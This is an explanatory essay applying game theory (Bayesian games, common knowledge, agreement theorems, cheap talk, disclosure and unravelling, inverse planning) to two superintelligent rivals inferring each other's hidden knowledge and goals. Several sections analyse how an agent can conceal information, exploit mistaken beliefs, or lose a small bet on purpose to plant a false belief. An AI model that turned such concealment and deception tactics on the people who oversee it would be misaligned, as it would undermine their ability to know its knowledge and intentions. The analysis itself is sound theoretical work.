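# How two superintelligent rivals could infer each other's hidden knowledge and plans

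## What each rival knows, and what it has to find out

When two agents compete and each has private information, each tries to work out what the other knows, wants and intends. Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, often with firms and armies in mind. AI researchers took up a more practical version, called opponent modelling, at first for games such as chess. Two superintelligent rivals are an extreme case. Both are far more capable than any human, neither is more capable than the other, and a channel between them can carry very large amounts of data. Each has facts and plans it has not disclosed, and each knows that the other is looking for them.

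Ted Chiang's novelette "Understand" (1991) depicts such a meeting. An experimental drug makes a man superhumanly intelligent. He comes into conflict with another superintelligent test subject and loses because his rival set up the decisive move days before he noticed it.

Superintelligence mostly gives an agent more resources. With more computation, it can check more hypotheses about its rival and follow each one further. It also draws better inferences from the same evidence, and its extra bandwidth lets it take in more evidence. These are large advantages over a person but not over an equal, because the sender of a message could have run any analysis on the draft that the recipient can run on the message. So we shouldn't expect two such agents to read each other as easily as either would read a human.

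Some obstacles shrink as computing power grows. One, mentioned in the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), is the difficulty of learning a rival's behaviour as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states and fixed rules for moving between them. This task is NP-complete, which in practice means that the worst cases soon become too hard for every known algorithm as the automaton gets bigger. More computing power lets an agent learn larger automata, but the limit rises slowly. No amount of computing power can recover a fact that has never affected what its holder says or does.

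### Three unknowns

An agent can learn what its rival knows without learning what the rival wants or will do. Suppose the agent establishes that its rival has found a flaw in a network they both depend on. The rival may not want to exploit the flaw, or it may want to and wait. An agent can also predict a rival's choice without knowing the reason for it. If it has watched the rival make the same choice a thousand times, it can forecast the next one quite well, at least until circumstances change.

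Albrecht and Stone's general definition of a model covers all of this. They define a model as a function that takes in some part of the observed history and returns a prediction about some property of the other agent, such as its next action, its class of behaviour, or its current goals and plans. In its narrower use, the term "opponent model" means an agent's representation of how the other chooses its actions, which the agent uses to predict what the other does next.

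The different kinds of ignorance about a rival overlap a good deal. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) distinguished not knowing what a strategy would physically bring about, not knowing what the players value, and not knowing which strategies they have. He then showed that the same gap can often be described in more than one of these ways. An army that does not know how many guns of a certain quality the enemy has can say that it does not know how much damage an attack would do, or that it does not know which attacks the enemy can make. Uncertainty about what a rival knows can also be described as uncertainty about its strategies. An agent that is unsure whether its rival has learned of some event is unsure whether the rival can follow a plan of the form "do one thing if the event happened and another if it did not".

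Harsanyi's last step was to treat a strategy the rival lacks as one it has but would never use, because the payoff is always terrible. All the uncertainty is then about payoffs. This is a bookkeeping device, but it lets a single description of an agent cover its secrets, resources and desires. Harsanyi called each possible description of a player a "type". An agent's type is everything private to it that affects its choices: what it knows, what it wants and what it believes about the other.

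### Beliefs about beliefs

The last item in that description is the difficult one. When two agents are each sure of their own goals and unsure of the other's, agent 1's choice depends on what it believes about agent 2's goals. It also depends on what agent 1 thinks agent 2 believes about agent 1's goals, since agent 2 will act on that belief. Next comes what agent 1 thinks agent 2 thinks agent 1 believes about agent 2's goals, and so on without end. This endless series is called a belief hierarchy. Each level is a probability distribution over the possible distributions one level down, and Harsanyi thought models that worked with the hierarchy directly would be "extremely complicated and cumbersome".

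He avoided this problem by assuming that a lottery takes place before the game. In his example, two firms compete on price. For each firm, one random draw sets its costs and finances, and another sets how much it learns about its competitor's. Both firms know the odds of every combination of results, but each sees only its own two results, which make up its type.

Write R(c₁, c₂) for the probability that the lottery gives agent 1 the type c₁ and agent 2 the type c₂. Agent 1, seeing that its own type is c₁, believes that its rival has type c₂ with the conditional probability

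R(c₂ | c₁) = R(c₁, c₂) / Σ R(c₁, c), with the sum running over every type c that agent 2 might have.

Agent 1 can do the same calculation from the standpoint of each type its rival might have, to find what that type would believe about agent 1. Weighting the results by R(c₂ | c₁) gives agent 1's beliefs about agent 2's beliefs. Repeating the step gives each further level of beliefs, so the regress remains but doesn't have to be written out.

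Harsanyi's method produces a belief hierarchy from a set of types. Whether every sensible hierarchy has a type to match it was a separate question, and a serious one, because an agent whose suspicions had no matching type would drop out of the theory. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, settled it. They started from a set S of possible facts about the game, such as its payoffs and strategies, and built upward: beliefs about S, then beliefs about S together with the other agent's beliefs about S, and so on. They asked two things of an agent. Its beliefs at a higher level must agree with its lower-level beliefs wherever the two cover the same ground, and it must be certain of its own beliefs. They proved that any finite stack of beliefs meeting these conditions extends to another level, and that the process has a limit, which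 contains a set T of all possible types. With two agents this set satisfies

T = Π(S × T),

where Π(X) stands for the set of all probability distributions over X. A type is therefore a joint probability distribution over the facts of the game and the other agent's types. The definition looks circular, since T appears on both sides. What Mertens and Zamir established is that a set with this property really exists. They assumed that S is compact, a topological condition that they argued costs little in practice, and Heifetz and Samet (1998), in *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs*, later proved that such a set exists without topological assumptions.

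However tangled two superintelligent rivals' suspicions of each other become, a consistent description of them exists so long as each agent's beliefs cohere. T is enormous even when S is finite, but Mertens and Zamir also proved that a model with finitely many states can come as close as one likes to any self-contained part of the full structure, so an agent with more computing power can use a finer approximation. However, agents with nearly the same beliefs may not act in nearly the same way. Kets (2014) points out in *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information* that the standard framework also assumes that players have an infinite depth of reasoning, meaning the number of layers of "I think that you think" an agent works through before it acts. Even an agent that could hold all of T in memory would still have to find out which type its rival is.

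### Common knowledge and the common prior

A fact is common knowledge between two agents when both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. This is a much stronger condition than both knowing it. If two agents have each secretly copied the same document, both know its contents, but neither knows that the other does. If someone reads the document aloud to them while each watches the other listen, the contents become common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits Friedell with the first mathematical analysis of the idea, in a 1967 technical report, and David Lewis with the first full philosophical analysis, in 1969. Writers usually attribute the endless-levels definition to Lewis too, but *What Is Common Knowledge?* (2012) calls this a mistake and finds no resemblance between that definition and Lewis's own formulation. A wide channel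 helps two agents create common knowledge if they both want it, but helps much less if one prefers to leave the other in doubt about what it has taken in.

Harsanyi's lottery also assumes that both players know its odds. This assumption is called the common prior, and it means that the players' beliefs differ only because they have received different information. *Bayesian Games*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, formally defines the common prior as a single probability distribution over facts and types that, when conditioned on any type, gives that type's beliefs.

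For two superintelligent rivals, the shared probability distribution is probably the most doubtful assumption in the framework. Two agents with different origins could start with different ideas about what sorts of agent exist and how common each sort is. Exchanging more data need not remove the difference, since each would interpret the data from its own starting point. Harsanyi also treated the shared distribution as an assumption, and he extended his theory to players whose beliefs fit no single distribution. He included a numerical example of how to exploit an opponent's mistaken beliefs.

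Mertens and Zamir found that an agent can use its own information alone to test whether the situation fits a common prior and, if so, calculate that prior. The agent assigns probability zero to the test being mistaken, but it can be fully confident in a false picture of its rival. More computation makes the test feasible for larger sets of types, but it doesn't bring the two rivals' starting beliefs any closer.

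### Matching pennies

An agent that knows its rival's type completely may still be unable to predict its next move. Matching pennies is about the smallest game in which this happens. Two players each put down a coin, heads up or tails up, without seeing the other's choice. One player, the matcher, gets +1 if the coins agree and −1 if they do not, and the other player gets the opposite amount. This makes it a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain always equals the other's loss. In *A very fast intro to classic game theory*, teaching notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, each player knows everyone's payoffs and available strategies, and knows that all the players know them.

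Suppose the matcher's rival shows heads with probability q. The matcher then earns an average of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 by showing heads and 1 − 2q by showing tails. If q is 0.6, heads earns 0.2 per round and is the matcher's best response, meaning the choice that earns the most against a given strategy. The matcher can exploit any q other than one half in this way, and the rival can likewise exploit a matcher who favors one side. To prevent this, each player does best to use a mixed strategy, which chooses at random among actions with fixed probabilities, and only the 50/50 mixture can't be exploited. When both play 50/50, each is making a best response to the other. A pair of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium, and matching pennies has no other.

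A more intelligent agent has no advantage against a player that picks heads or tails at random with equal probability. Even a perfect model of that player predicts only that heads and tails are equally likely, so the agent earns zero on average, as it would by guessing. This holds only if the choices are truly random. If the player generates them from a formula, a rival with enough computing power could recover the formula and predict them. Two agents also can't both predict each other's choices perfectly and act on those predictions, because their choices would have to match every time for one to win and differ every time for the other to win.

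So in this game, a model of the rival helps only when the rival departs from 50/50. Much of opponent modelling grew out of similar observations. Albrecht and Stone recount that early game programs chose their moves against a worst-case opponent that made no mistakes. Researchers then realised that programs could do better against real players by exploiting their biases and limited computation. An agent facing an equal superintelligence cannot assume that its rival has such weaknesses.

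### The two-table game

In matching pennies, the players are uncertain about each other's actions, but no facts are hidden. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) includes a slightly larger game with a hidden fact among the elementary examples of a theory that Aumann and Maschler introduced in the 1960s. A fair lottery picks one of two payoff tables, A or B, and the chosen table applies in every round. Each entry in a table is the amount the column player pays the row player.

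| Row player's choice | Table A, Left | Table A, Right | Table B, Left | Table B, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the row player learns which table the lottery picked. The two then play many rounds. In each round, the row player chooses Top or Bottom and the column player simultaneously chooses Left or Right. Both then see the two choices but not the payoff. If they saw it, a single payoff of 1 would reveal the table. Both players care about their average payoff over the long run.

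The column player knows what its rival wants, because the game is zero-sum. The only thing it doesn't know is whether the payoffs come from table A or table B. The belief hierarchy is also simple enough to write down. The row player has two possible types, one that has seen A and one that has seen B. The column player has a single type, which gives each table probability one half. The row player is certain that the column player holds this belief, the column player is certain that the row player is certain of it, and so on at every higher level.

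Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the column player has secretly looked at the table, with the odds again common knowledge. The column player now has three possible types, because it may have seen A, seen B, or seen nothing. The common prior puts 0.45 on each table with an uninformed column player and 0.05 on each table with an informed one. A row player that has seen A therefore assigns probability 0.9 to facing an uninformed rival and 0.1 to facing one that knows everything it knows. A column player that did look knows the table, and also knows how unlikely the row player thinks that is. If the row player has a detector that sometimes catches the spying, the number of types increases again. A superintelligent agent could keep track of far more types than a person could, but it would have difficulty telling which type its rival actually is.

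In the original version, the column player can learn about the table only from the row player's moves, and the row player can use what it knows only by letting its moves depend on the table. How far it should do so has an exact answer, which depends on how much those moves reveal. Suppose the row player's strategy is to play Top three times in four under Table A and one time in four under Table B. If the column player sees Top in the opening round, the probability of A rises from one half to three quarters. If the strategy is instead to play Top half the time under either table, seeing Top leaves the probability at one half. As Renault notes, the column player needs to know the row player's strategy to work out its new belief, and no rule of the game requires the row player to reveal it.

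## Inferring hidden knowledge from messages and silence

In the two-table game, the column player can learn only from its rival's moves. Most rivals can also talk, and a wide channel lets them say a great deal. What an agent learns from these messages depends mostly on whether the speaker wants to inform it. The simplest case is two agents that have no secrets to protect and always report their beliefs truthfully. Rivals don't behave like this, but some of the limits that honest agents face also apply to them.

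### Why honest agents end up agreeing

Aumann's agreement theorem, from *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), applies to two agents that have a common prior but have since received different private information. If the probabilities they now give the same event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal.

In *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026) restate the theorem in a form that has a short proof. If the agents' probabilities q₁ and q₂ are common knowledge, there is some situation B that both agents recognise when it occurs, and in which agent 1's probability is always q₁ and agent 2's is always q₂. Agent 1 may distinguish several cases within B, but its probability is q₁ in each, so its average over B is also q₁. By the same reasoning, agent 2's average is q₂. Under a common prior the two averages are equal, so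 q₁ = q₂. Pawlowitsch and colleagues also prove that when q₁ and q₂ are only nearly common knowledge, the difference between them is bounded.

Neither agent needs to know what evidence the other has. But two agents that have just told each other their probabilities are usually not in the situation Aumann described, because each announcement gives the listener a reason to change its own probability. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) studied what happens when two agents take turns announcing their probabilities, each updating on the other's last announcement. If the number of possible states is finite, the exchange always ends in agreement.

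In a small example, a hidden data centre is equally likely to be at any of nine sites, and the agents want to estimate the probability that it is at site 3 or 4. Agent 1's sensor shows whether it is at sites 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Agent 2's sensor shows whether it is at sites 1–4, 5–8 or 9. Both agents know how both sensors work. The data centre is actually at site 1.

1. Agent 1 has narrowed the site down to 1–3 and announces 1/3. It would have announced 1/3 for the group 4–6 too, but 0 for 7–9, so everyone can now rule out 7–9.
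2. Agent 2 has narrowed the site down to 1–4 and announces 1/2. With a reading of 5–8 it would have been left with sites 5 and 6 and announced 0, so everyone can now rule those out.
3. Agent 1 has learned nothing new and announces 1/3 again. Had its sensor shown 4–6, it would by now be certain of site 4 and would have announced 1. So agent 2 can rule out site 4.
4. Agent 2 is left with sites 1–3 and announces 1/3.

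Agent 2 learned the most from the third message, in which agent 1 only repeated its estimate. An unchanged estimate can be as informative as a changed one, provided the listener knows what would have changed it. Agent 2 could draw its conclusion only because it knew what agent 1's sensor would have shown at every site. This condition is hard for rivals to meet, because a rival has good reason to hide what sensors it has.

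### How many messages agreement takes

Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two agents need at most 1/(δε²) messages to bring their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1 within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is a thousand messages, though he had first conjectured that the exchange would often be extremely long. The bound does not depend on how much the agents know.

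The proof tracks the average, over the common prior, of the square of an agent's estimate. After one agent hears the other's estimate and updates on it, the listener's average square exceeds the speaker's by exactly the average squared gap between their estimates. As long as the estimates differ by more than ε with probability above δ, each message raises the average square by more than δε². Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the average square is at most 1, and this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

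The messages can also be very short. Both agents can calculate what an outsider would estimate if it shared the common prior and heard the whole conversation but had no private information. Each agent then only has to report whether its own estimate is well above the outsider's, well below it, or about the same, which takes two bits per message. The number of messages is still of the order of 1/(δε²), though with a much larger constant factor, so bandwidth hardly constrains approximate agreement. For exact agreement, Aaronson notes that two agents who each hold n bits of information have to exchange all 2n bits in the worst case.

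An agent could also use Aaronson's analysis to test whether a rival shares its priors and reports its estimates honestly. A Bayesian agent's best forecast of its own future estimate is its present one, so it can't expect to drift in a particular direction. Once it has announced that estimate, the same number is its best forecast of the other agent's next estimate. In his example, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5% and Alice announces 90%. Alice should expect Bob's next figure to be 90% on average. Human arguments don't go like this. If a superintelligent agent's reported estimates keep drifting in a direction its listener can predict, either the two have different priors or the reports are not honest.

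Calculating the estimates is much harder than sending them. If the state of the world takes n bits to describe, there are up to 2ⁿ possible states to average over. Aaronson therefore studied agents that can only draw random samples of the states either agent might consider possible and evaluate the quantity in each sample. They add a little random noise to their messages to hide small errors in their calculations. He proved that such agents can hold a conversation that even a referee with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish from one between perfect Bayesians. The work required does not depend on n, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion when ε = δ = 0.1. No physically possible computer could do that much work, even a superintelligent one. However, this result applies to one particular procedure, and Aaronson expected others to improve on it.

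Later authors have tried to do without the common prior, the assumption that two rivals are most likely to violate. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, proved that two agents with different priors can still reach agreement by exchanging on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states. His agents both want to agree, and they can arrive at a common prior during the exchange. But the number of messages now depends on the size of the subject. If a state takes 100 bits to describe, D is about 10³⁰, so extra bandwidth helps only with small questions.

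*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation required by replacing Bayesian reasoning with calibration, meaning that an agent's stated probabilities match how often things actually happen. This calibration must also hold given what the other agent has just said, so when an agent says 0.7 just after hearing 0.4, the event should occur 70% of the time. If both agents satisfy this condition over a long series of daily predictions, then on all but a fraction δ of days their predictions come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. This matches Aaronson's bound without assuming a prior, and ordinary algorithms can achieve the calibration efficiently.

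Both agents must see the right answer at the end of each day. This suits two agents that forecast prices or the weather, but a rival's best-kept secret is a single fact that may never come out.

### Agreeing without learning

All of these bounds measure how close the two estimates are, not how much either agent has learned. Suppose agent 1 holds a bit x and agent 2 holds a bit y, each equally likely to be 0 or 1 and independent of the other, and both agents estimate the probability that the bits differ. Agent 1 knows x but not y, so its estimate is 1/2, and likewise for agent 2. They announce these estimates and agree at once. Each agent would have announced 1/2 whichever bit it held, so neither has learned anything, and further rounds won't change that. If they had stated their bits instead, both would know whether the bits differ.

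In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) use this example to show that agents can agree without pooling their knowledge, and then give a condition under which agreement does pool it. The condition is that whenever the agents' combined information allows a better prediction than always giving the average, at least one agent can also beat the average, if only slightly, with its own information. The two-bit case fails this condition because each bit is worthless without the other. When the condition holds, agents who exchange only predictions can match the best predictor in a given class that uses both sets of data.

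A well-chosen question can in fact draw out everything. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, constructed a case in which it does. Three independent bits b₁, b₂ and b₃ are each +1 or −1. Agent 1 sees b₁ and b₃, and agent 2 sees b₂. The probability of some event is

0.5 + 0.20·b₁ + 0.15·b₁b₂ + 0.10·b₁b₂b₃.

Suppose the bits are +1, −1 and +1. Agent 1 doesn't know b₂, so the terms that involve it average out to zero, and agent 1 announces 0.70. Agent 2 concludes that b₁ is +1, adds the term with its own bit, and announces 0.55. Agent 1 concludes that b₂ is −1 and announces 0.45, which is the correct figure. Agent 2 can work out b₃ from this third message, so each agent has now learned every bit the other held.

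Now the agents can say only whether they think the event is more likely than not. Agent 1 says yes. Agent 2, whose estimate is 0.55, also says yes. It would have said yes with either value of b₂, so Agent 1 learns nothing and says yes again. They agree on the wrong answer, which happens a quarter of the time with these weights.

An agent that answers its rival's questions with exact probabilities may therefore reveal much more than it meant to. Rounding the answers gives some protection, but consistent exaggeration gives almost none. Shi and colleagues considered a speaker that overstates its confidence by a fixed factor and leans towards whatever the other agent said last. They showed that a listener can learn this rule from past reports and outcomes, then recover the original estimate. This works for any distortion that keeps different estimates distinct, so the speaker can hide information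 only by giving the same report for different beliefs.

They also tested current language models on a maze task in which each agent saw a different view of the same maze. Teams whose models stated probabilities in words often did no better than teams whose models just named a move. Correcting the probabilities for known biases consistently improved the results.

Agents that agree quickly can also choose a poor action. Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, studied agents with common interests that talk before someone acts on their behalf. They constructed cases in which the best possible conversation needs c bits, and the agents agree immediately on which action seems best but earn at most 2^(−c/2), where the highest possible reward is 1. With c = 10, that is about 0.03. If the agents continue until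 their agreement would never change again, they are guaranteed at least 2^(−c/2), but the number of rounds may grow in proportion to the number of things each might have observed, even though an agent with a million possible observations could state its own in 20 bits.

They also found an efficient way to design good short conversations, but the number of bits required grows exponentially with c. If the decisions have to be perfect, no efficient method can avoid this growth in general unless P = NP. An agent could avoid the extra bits if it had enough computing power to search through every short protocol, but it wouldn't need to if its channel were wide enough to carry them.

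For rivals, the two-bit example is probably the most important result here. An agent can be candid on every topic its rival raises and still reveal nothing if the rival doesn't know which question to ask.

### What a bet reveals

A rival also has reasons to lie, so an agent may prefer to watch what the rival is willing to bet. Suppose two agents each have a strength from 1 to 100, with every value equally likely, and each knows only its own. Each can accept or decline an even-money bet that it is the stronger, and the bet goes ahead only if both accept. If their strengths are equal, nobody pays.

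An agent with a score of 60 should consider only the rivals that would accept the bet, even though it beats 59 of the 100 possible scores. An agent with a score of 1 can never win, so it has no reason to accept. Once agents with that score are excluded, an agent with a score of 2 can at best tie, so it has no reason to accept either. The same then applies to a score of 3, and so on up to 100, where an agent can hope only to tie with another 100, so no agent can expect to gain by betting.

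Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved the general result, known as the no-trade theorem. If traders share a common prior and have already made every trade that benefits them all, new private information can't make it common knowledge that everyone is willing to trade again and that someone expects to gain. For a simple bet, the proof repeats Aumann's averaging step. If both agents' willingness to bet is common knowledge, and agent 1 expects to gain in every case consistent with that common knowledge, then its average gain across those cases is positive. The same holds for agent 2. But one agent's gain is the other's loss, so the two averages must add up to zero and can't both be positive.

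An offer from a better-informed rival is therefore itself evidence. Before accepting, the recipient should ask what the rival would have to know for the offer to be worth making, and update on the answer. More computing power lets the recipient take this reasoning further and consider more explanations, but it won't always identify the right one. The rival may be trading to insure itself or, if the two lack a common prior, betting because it started from different beliefs. The recipient can't easily tell whether the rival has secret information or an unusual prior. The rival might also lose a small bet on purpose to plant a false belief.

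### What a rival's word is worth

In the two-table game, the column player can learn nothing from a spoken claim. Suppose the row player announces which table is in force and the column player believes it. On hearing "A", the column player would choose Right, where it never loses anything under Table A, and on hearing "B" it would choose Left. So a row player that has seen Table B would announce A, play Bottom and win 1, and one that has seen Table A would announce B, play Top and win 1. If the column player noticed this and believed the opposite of every announcement, the row player would start telling the truth, so the column player does best to ignore the announcements.

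*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed cases between this kind of conflict and full common interest. Its model is called cheap talk because the messages don't directly affect either side's payoff and nobody can check them. A sender knows a number θ, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action a. The receiver wants a to equal θ, while the sender wants it to equal θ + b, where b is the sender's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between a and its own target. For example, the sender could be an agent that wants its rival to slightly overestimate its defences, with b = 1/20.

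Exact reports can't stay credible, because if the receiver believed them, a sender with θ = 0.30 would report 0.35. The receiver would learn to subtract 0.05, the sender would then add more, and so on. The sender can be believed if it only names one of a few broad categories, because to exaggerate it would have to name a higher category, which would usually overstate θ by more than the 0.05 it wants.

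To find the categories, call the cut-offs between them t₁, t₂ and so on, with t₀ = 0. A receiver that learns only the category chooses its midpoint. A sender exactly at the cut-off tᵢ must be indifferent between claiming the category below it and the category above it, so its target tᵢ + b has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. Rearranged, this condition becomes

(tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

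Each category is wider than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.2 here. If there are three categories and the lowest has width w, then w + (w + 0.2) + (w + 0.4) = 1, so w is about 0.13 and the cut-offs lie at about 0.13 and 0.47. With four categories, the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2, which is more than the whole range. So the sender has at most three distinguishable messages, and however much supporting argument it sends, the receiver learns only which of three intervals contains θ.

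The message reduces the receiver's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.016, but it carries only about 1.4 bits of information about θ. The calculation depends on the size of the conflict, not on either agent's intelligence. A bias of b allows N categories only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. A bias of 1/200 allows up to ten categories. With a bias of 1/4 or more, only one is possible, so the receiver learns nothing. These limits apply to a single message in one direction. Krishna and Morgan (2004) showed in *The Art of Conversation* that several rounds of two-way talk can convey more.

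### What silence gives away

An agent can sometimes support its claims with evidence its rival can check, such as a mathematical proof or a working exploit. It then can't lie, but it can choose what to show. Grossman and Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, showed why withholding evidence may not work. Suppose an agent wants its rival to think its defences are as strong as possible. Their strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent can prove the exact figure. If the rival took silence to mean average strength, 0.5, every agent above 0.5 would show its evidence. Those still silent would then average 0.25, so every agent above 0.25 would show its evidence too. The same reasoning repeats until only the very weakest agents have nothing to gain by showing their evidence.

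Economists call this unravelling. Where it applies, the rival can learn everything by assuming the worst about whatever an agent leaves out, even if the rival isn't clever or well connected. How much an agent can hide therefore depends largely on when unravelling stops.

One case is when the sender doesn't want to stand out. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) explain in *From Design to Disclosure* that the classical argument works only if every group of agents that might hide together includes at least one that would rather be recognised. The two-table game has no such agent. A row player that proved which table is in force would earn nothing from then on, because the column player could always choose the column where it loses nothing. Both types of row player therefore stay silent, and the column player learns nothing about the table from their silence. Ali and colleagues mention a buyer in a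 similar position, who is charged exactly what a good is worth to them if they prove that value to the seller. They show that under such conditions many outcomes are possible, from full disclosure to none.

Unravelling also depends on the receiver reacting to every small improvement in its estimate. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) describes a buyer with only three choices. It buys a product with an add-on if it expects the quality to be at least 3/4, buys the product alone if it expects between 1/2 and 3/4, and otherwise buys nothing. Quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the seller can prove any true statement about it.

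If the seller profits only from the add-on, it can prove that the quality is at least 1/2 and reveal nothing more. The average quality above 1/2 is exactly 3/4, so the buyer takes the add-on. A seller with a quality of 0.9 could prove more, but has no reason to. If the product alone earns the seller half as much as the full package, its best strategy includes truthfully saying that the quality is either between 1/4 and 5/16 or above 11/16. The average over these two ranges is again exactly 3/4, so the buyer takes the add-on even when the quality is only 0.3.

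Full disclosure is still possible in these examples, so the model alone doesn't determine what a seller will do. But a rival that only has to decide whether to attack or hold back is in much the same position as this buyer. Its opponent needs to move the rival's estimate only as far as the next threshold, however finely the rival can calculate.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, identified a third exception, which is probably the most relevant to rivals. The sender may have no evidence to show. Go back to the agent that wants to look strong, and suppose there is a 1/2 chance that it has no proof of its strength and no way to prove that it has none. Agents with proof will show it if their strength is above some cut-off x and stay silent otherwise. The silent agents are then a mixture. Half of all agents have no evidence, and their average strength is 1/2. A further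 share of x/2 are hiding evidence, and their average strength is x/2. The average over everyone who stays silent is

(1/2 · 1/2 + x/2 · x/2) / (1/2 + x/2) = (1 + x²) / (2(1 + x)).

An agent exactly at the cut-off must do equally well by speaking or staying silent, so this average must equal x. That gives x² + 2x − 1 = 0, so x is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Agents with strengths below 0.41 stay silent, and the rival can't tell them apart from agents with nothing to show. There is a 29% chance that a silent agent is holding something back.

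The same calculation works for any probability q that the sender has no evidence, and the cut-off is √q / (1 + √q). More capable agents probably face a lower q, because a rival won't easily believe that a superintelligence has failed to measure its own defences. But the cut-off falls slowly. Agents below 0.09 can still hide when q is 1/100, and those below 0.01 can when q is 1/10,000. The rivals also need to agree on q. If the receiver thinks the sender almost certainly has evidence and the sender doesn't realise this, the sender will stay silent and look weaker than it expected.

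Unravelling can also stop when disclosure has a downside, as Ali and colleagues note. For two superintelligent rivals, the main downside might be giving away the information itself. An agent that proves it has broken its rival's encryption gives the rival a reason to change the keys. If it stays silent instead, the rival can't tell it from an agent that never broke the encryption.

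## Inferring goals and knowledge from actions

An agent that refuses to talk still can't compete for long without acting, and its actions depend on what it knows and wants. A rival can try to infer both from those actions, usually by inverse planning. The rival lists the combinations of knowledge and goals the agent might have, works out what the agent would do in that situation under each one, and shifts its belief towards those that made the agent's actions likely.

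### How inverse planning works

The last step uses Bayes' rule. Write P(θ) for the observer's belief, before the rival acts, that the rival has type θ, and P(a | θ) for the probability that this type would choose action a. After seeing a, the observer should believe in type θ with probability

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) P(θ′), where the sum runs over every type θ′ on the list.

The planning comes in when the observer calculates P(a | θ). It could assume that every type always takes its best action, but then a single mistake by the rival would rule out the true type for good. Researchers therefore often assume that choices are noisy. In the version that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. If type θ expects action a to be worth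 Q(a, θ), then

P(a | θ) = exp(β Q(a, θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(a′, θ)), with the sum running over every available action a′.

In this formula, called the softmax rule, β measures how reliably the rival picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at very large β it almost never makes a mistake.

In the two-table game, suppose the column player thinks its rival expects Left 62% of the time. Under Table A, Top is then worth 0.62 to the row player and Bottom is worth nothing. Under Table B, Top is worth nothing and Bottom is worth 0.38. By the softmax rule with β at about 2.2, the row player will choose Top 80% of the time under Table A and 30% of the time under Table B.

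The column player starts with a belief of 0.50 in Table A. When it sees Top, its belief rises to

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.73.

A second Top raises the belief in Table A to 0.88. Each Top multiplies the odds on Table A by 8/3 and each Bottom by 2/7, so a Bottom in the third round would lower the belief to 0.67.

As before, the belief stays at 0.50 if the column player knows that its rival chooses Top equally often under both tables. Neither a million rounds nor more computing power would change that.

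Computing power does matter for the planning, because the observer has to solve a candidate type's planning problem to find out what that type would do. For an equally capable rival, this may be as hard as planning the observer's own moves, and the observer has to do it for every type on the list. Albrecht and Stone note that the number of possible plans often grows exponentially when an agent builds its plans out of smaller ones, and that in many settings an observer can't see actions directly and has to infer them from changes in the environment. Better sensors would help with that inference. The planning takes still more computation if the rival's plans depend on its own model of the observer.

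### Separating goals from beliefs

The column player could learn about the table from Top only because it knew that its rival wanted to be paid. Suppose it isn't sure of this, and thinks the row player might want to receive as little as possible. The softmax rule, with the same β, gives these chances of Top:

| Row player's goal | Under Table A | Under Table B |
|---|---|---|
| Receive as much as possible | 80% | 30% |
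| Receive as little as possible | 20% | 70% |

If all four combinations are equally likely at the start, seeing the row player choose Top once leaves the column player's belief in Table A at exactly 0.50. A second Top raises it only to 0.54, compared with 0.88 when the goal was known. Even this small rise depends on the assumed gap between 80% and 70%. A row player that never made mistakes would choose Top every time if it wanted money and knew the table was A, and also if it wanted to lose money and knew the table was B. The column player would soon learn that one of these two descriptions was right, but it could never tell which one.

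The same problem comes up whenever an observer is unsure of both a rival's goals and its knowledge. A rival that copies its data to a distant site may want only to be left alone and expect an attack, or it may be planning an attack and expect retaliation.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the ambiguity gets much worse if the observer also has to work out how well the rival plans. They were writing about AI systems that try to learn what humans want, but their central proofs apply to any agent. They assumed that the observer knows the agent's full policy π, meaning what it would do in every situation. They then split the policy into a reward function R, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour, so that p(R) = π. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed policy, such as one that ignores the reward and always follows π. Even an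 observer who knows the full policy therefore can't rule out any goal without making assumptions about the planner.

An observer who prefers the simplest explanation of an agent's actions can still end up with an absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function, and found that some absurd explanations are about as short as any can be. In one, the agent wants nothing and just follows its policy. In another, it gets a reward of 1 for whatever action it takes, and takes that action for the reward. Both need little code beyond the policy itself, and every explanation has to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter.

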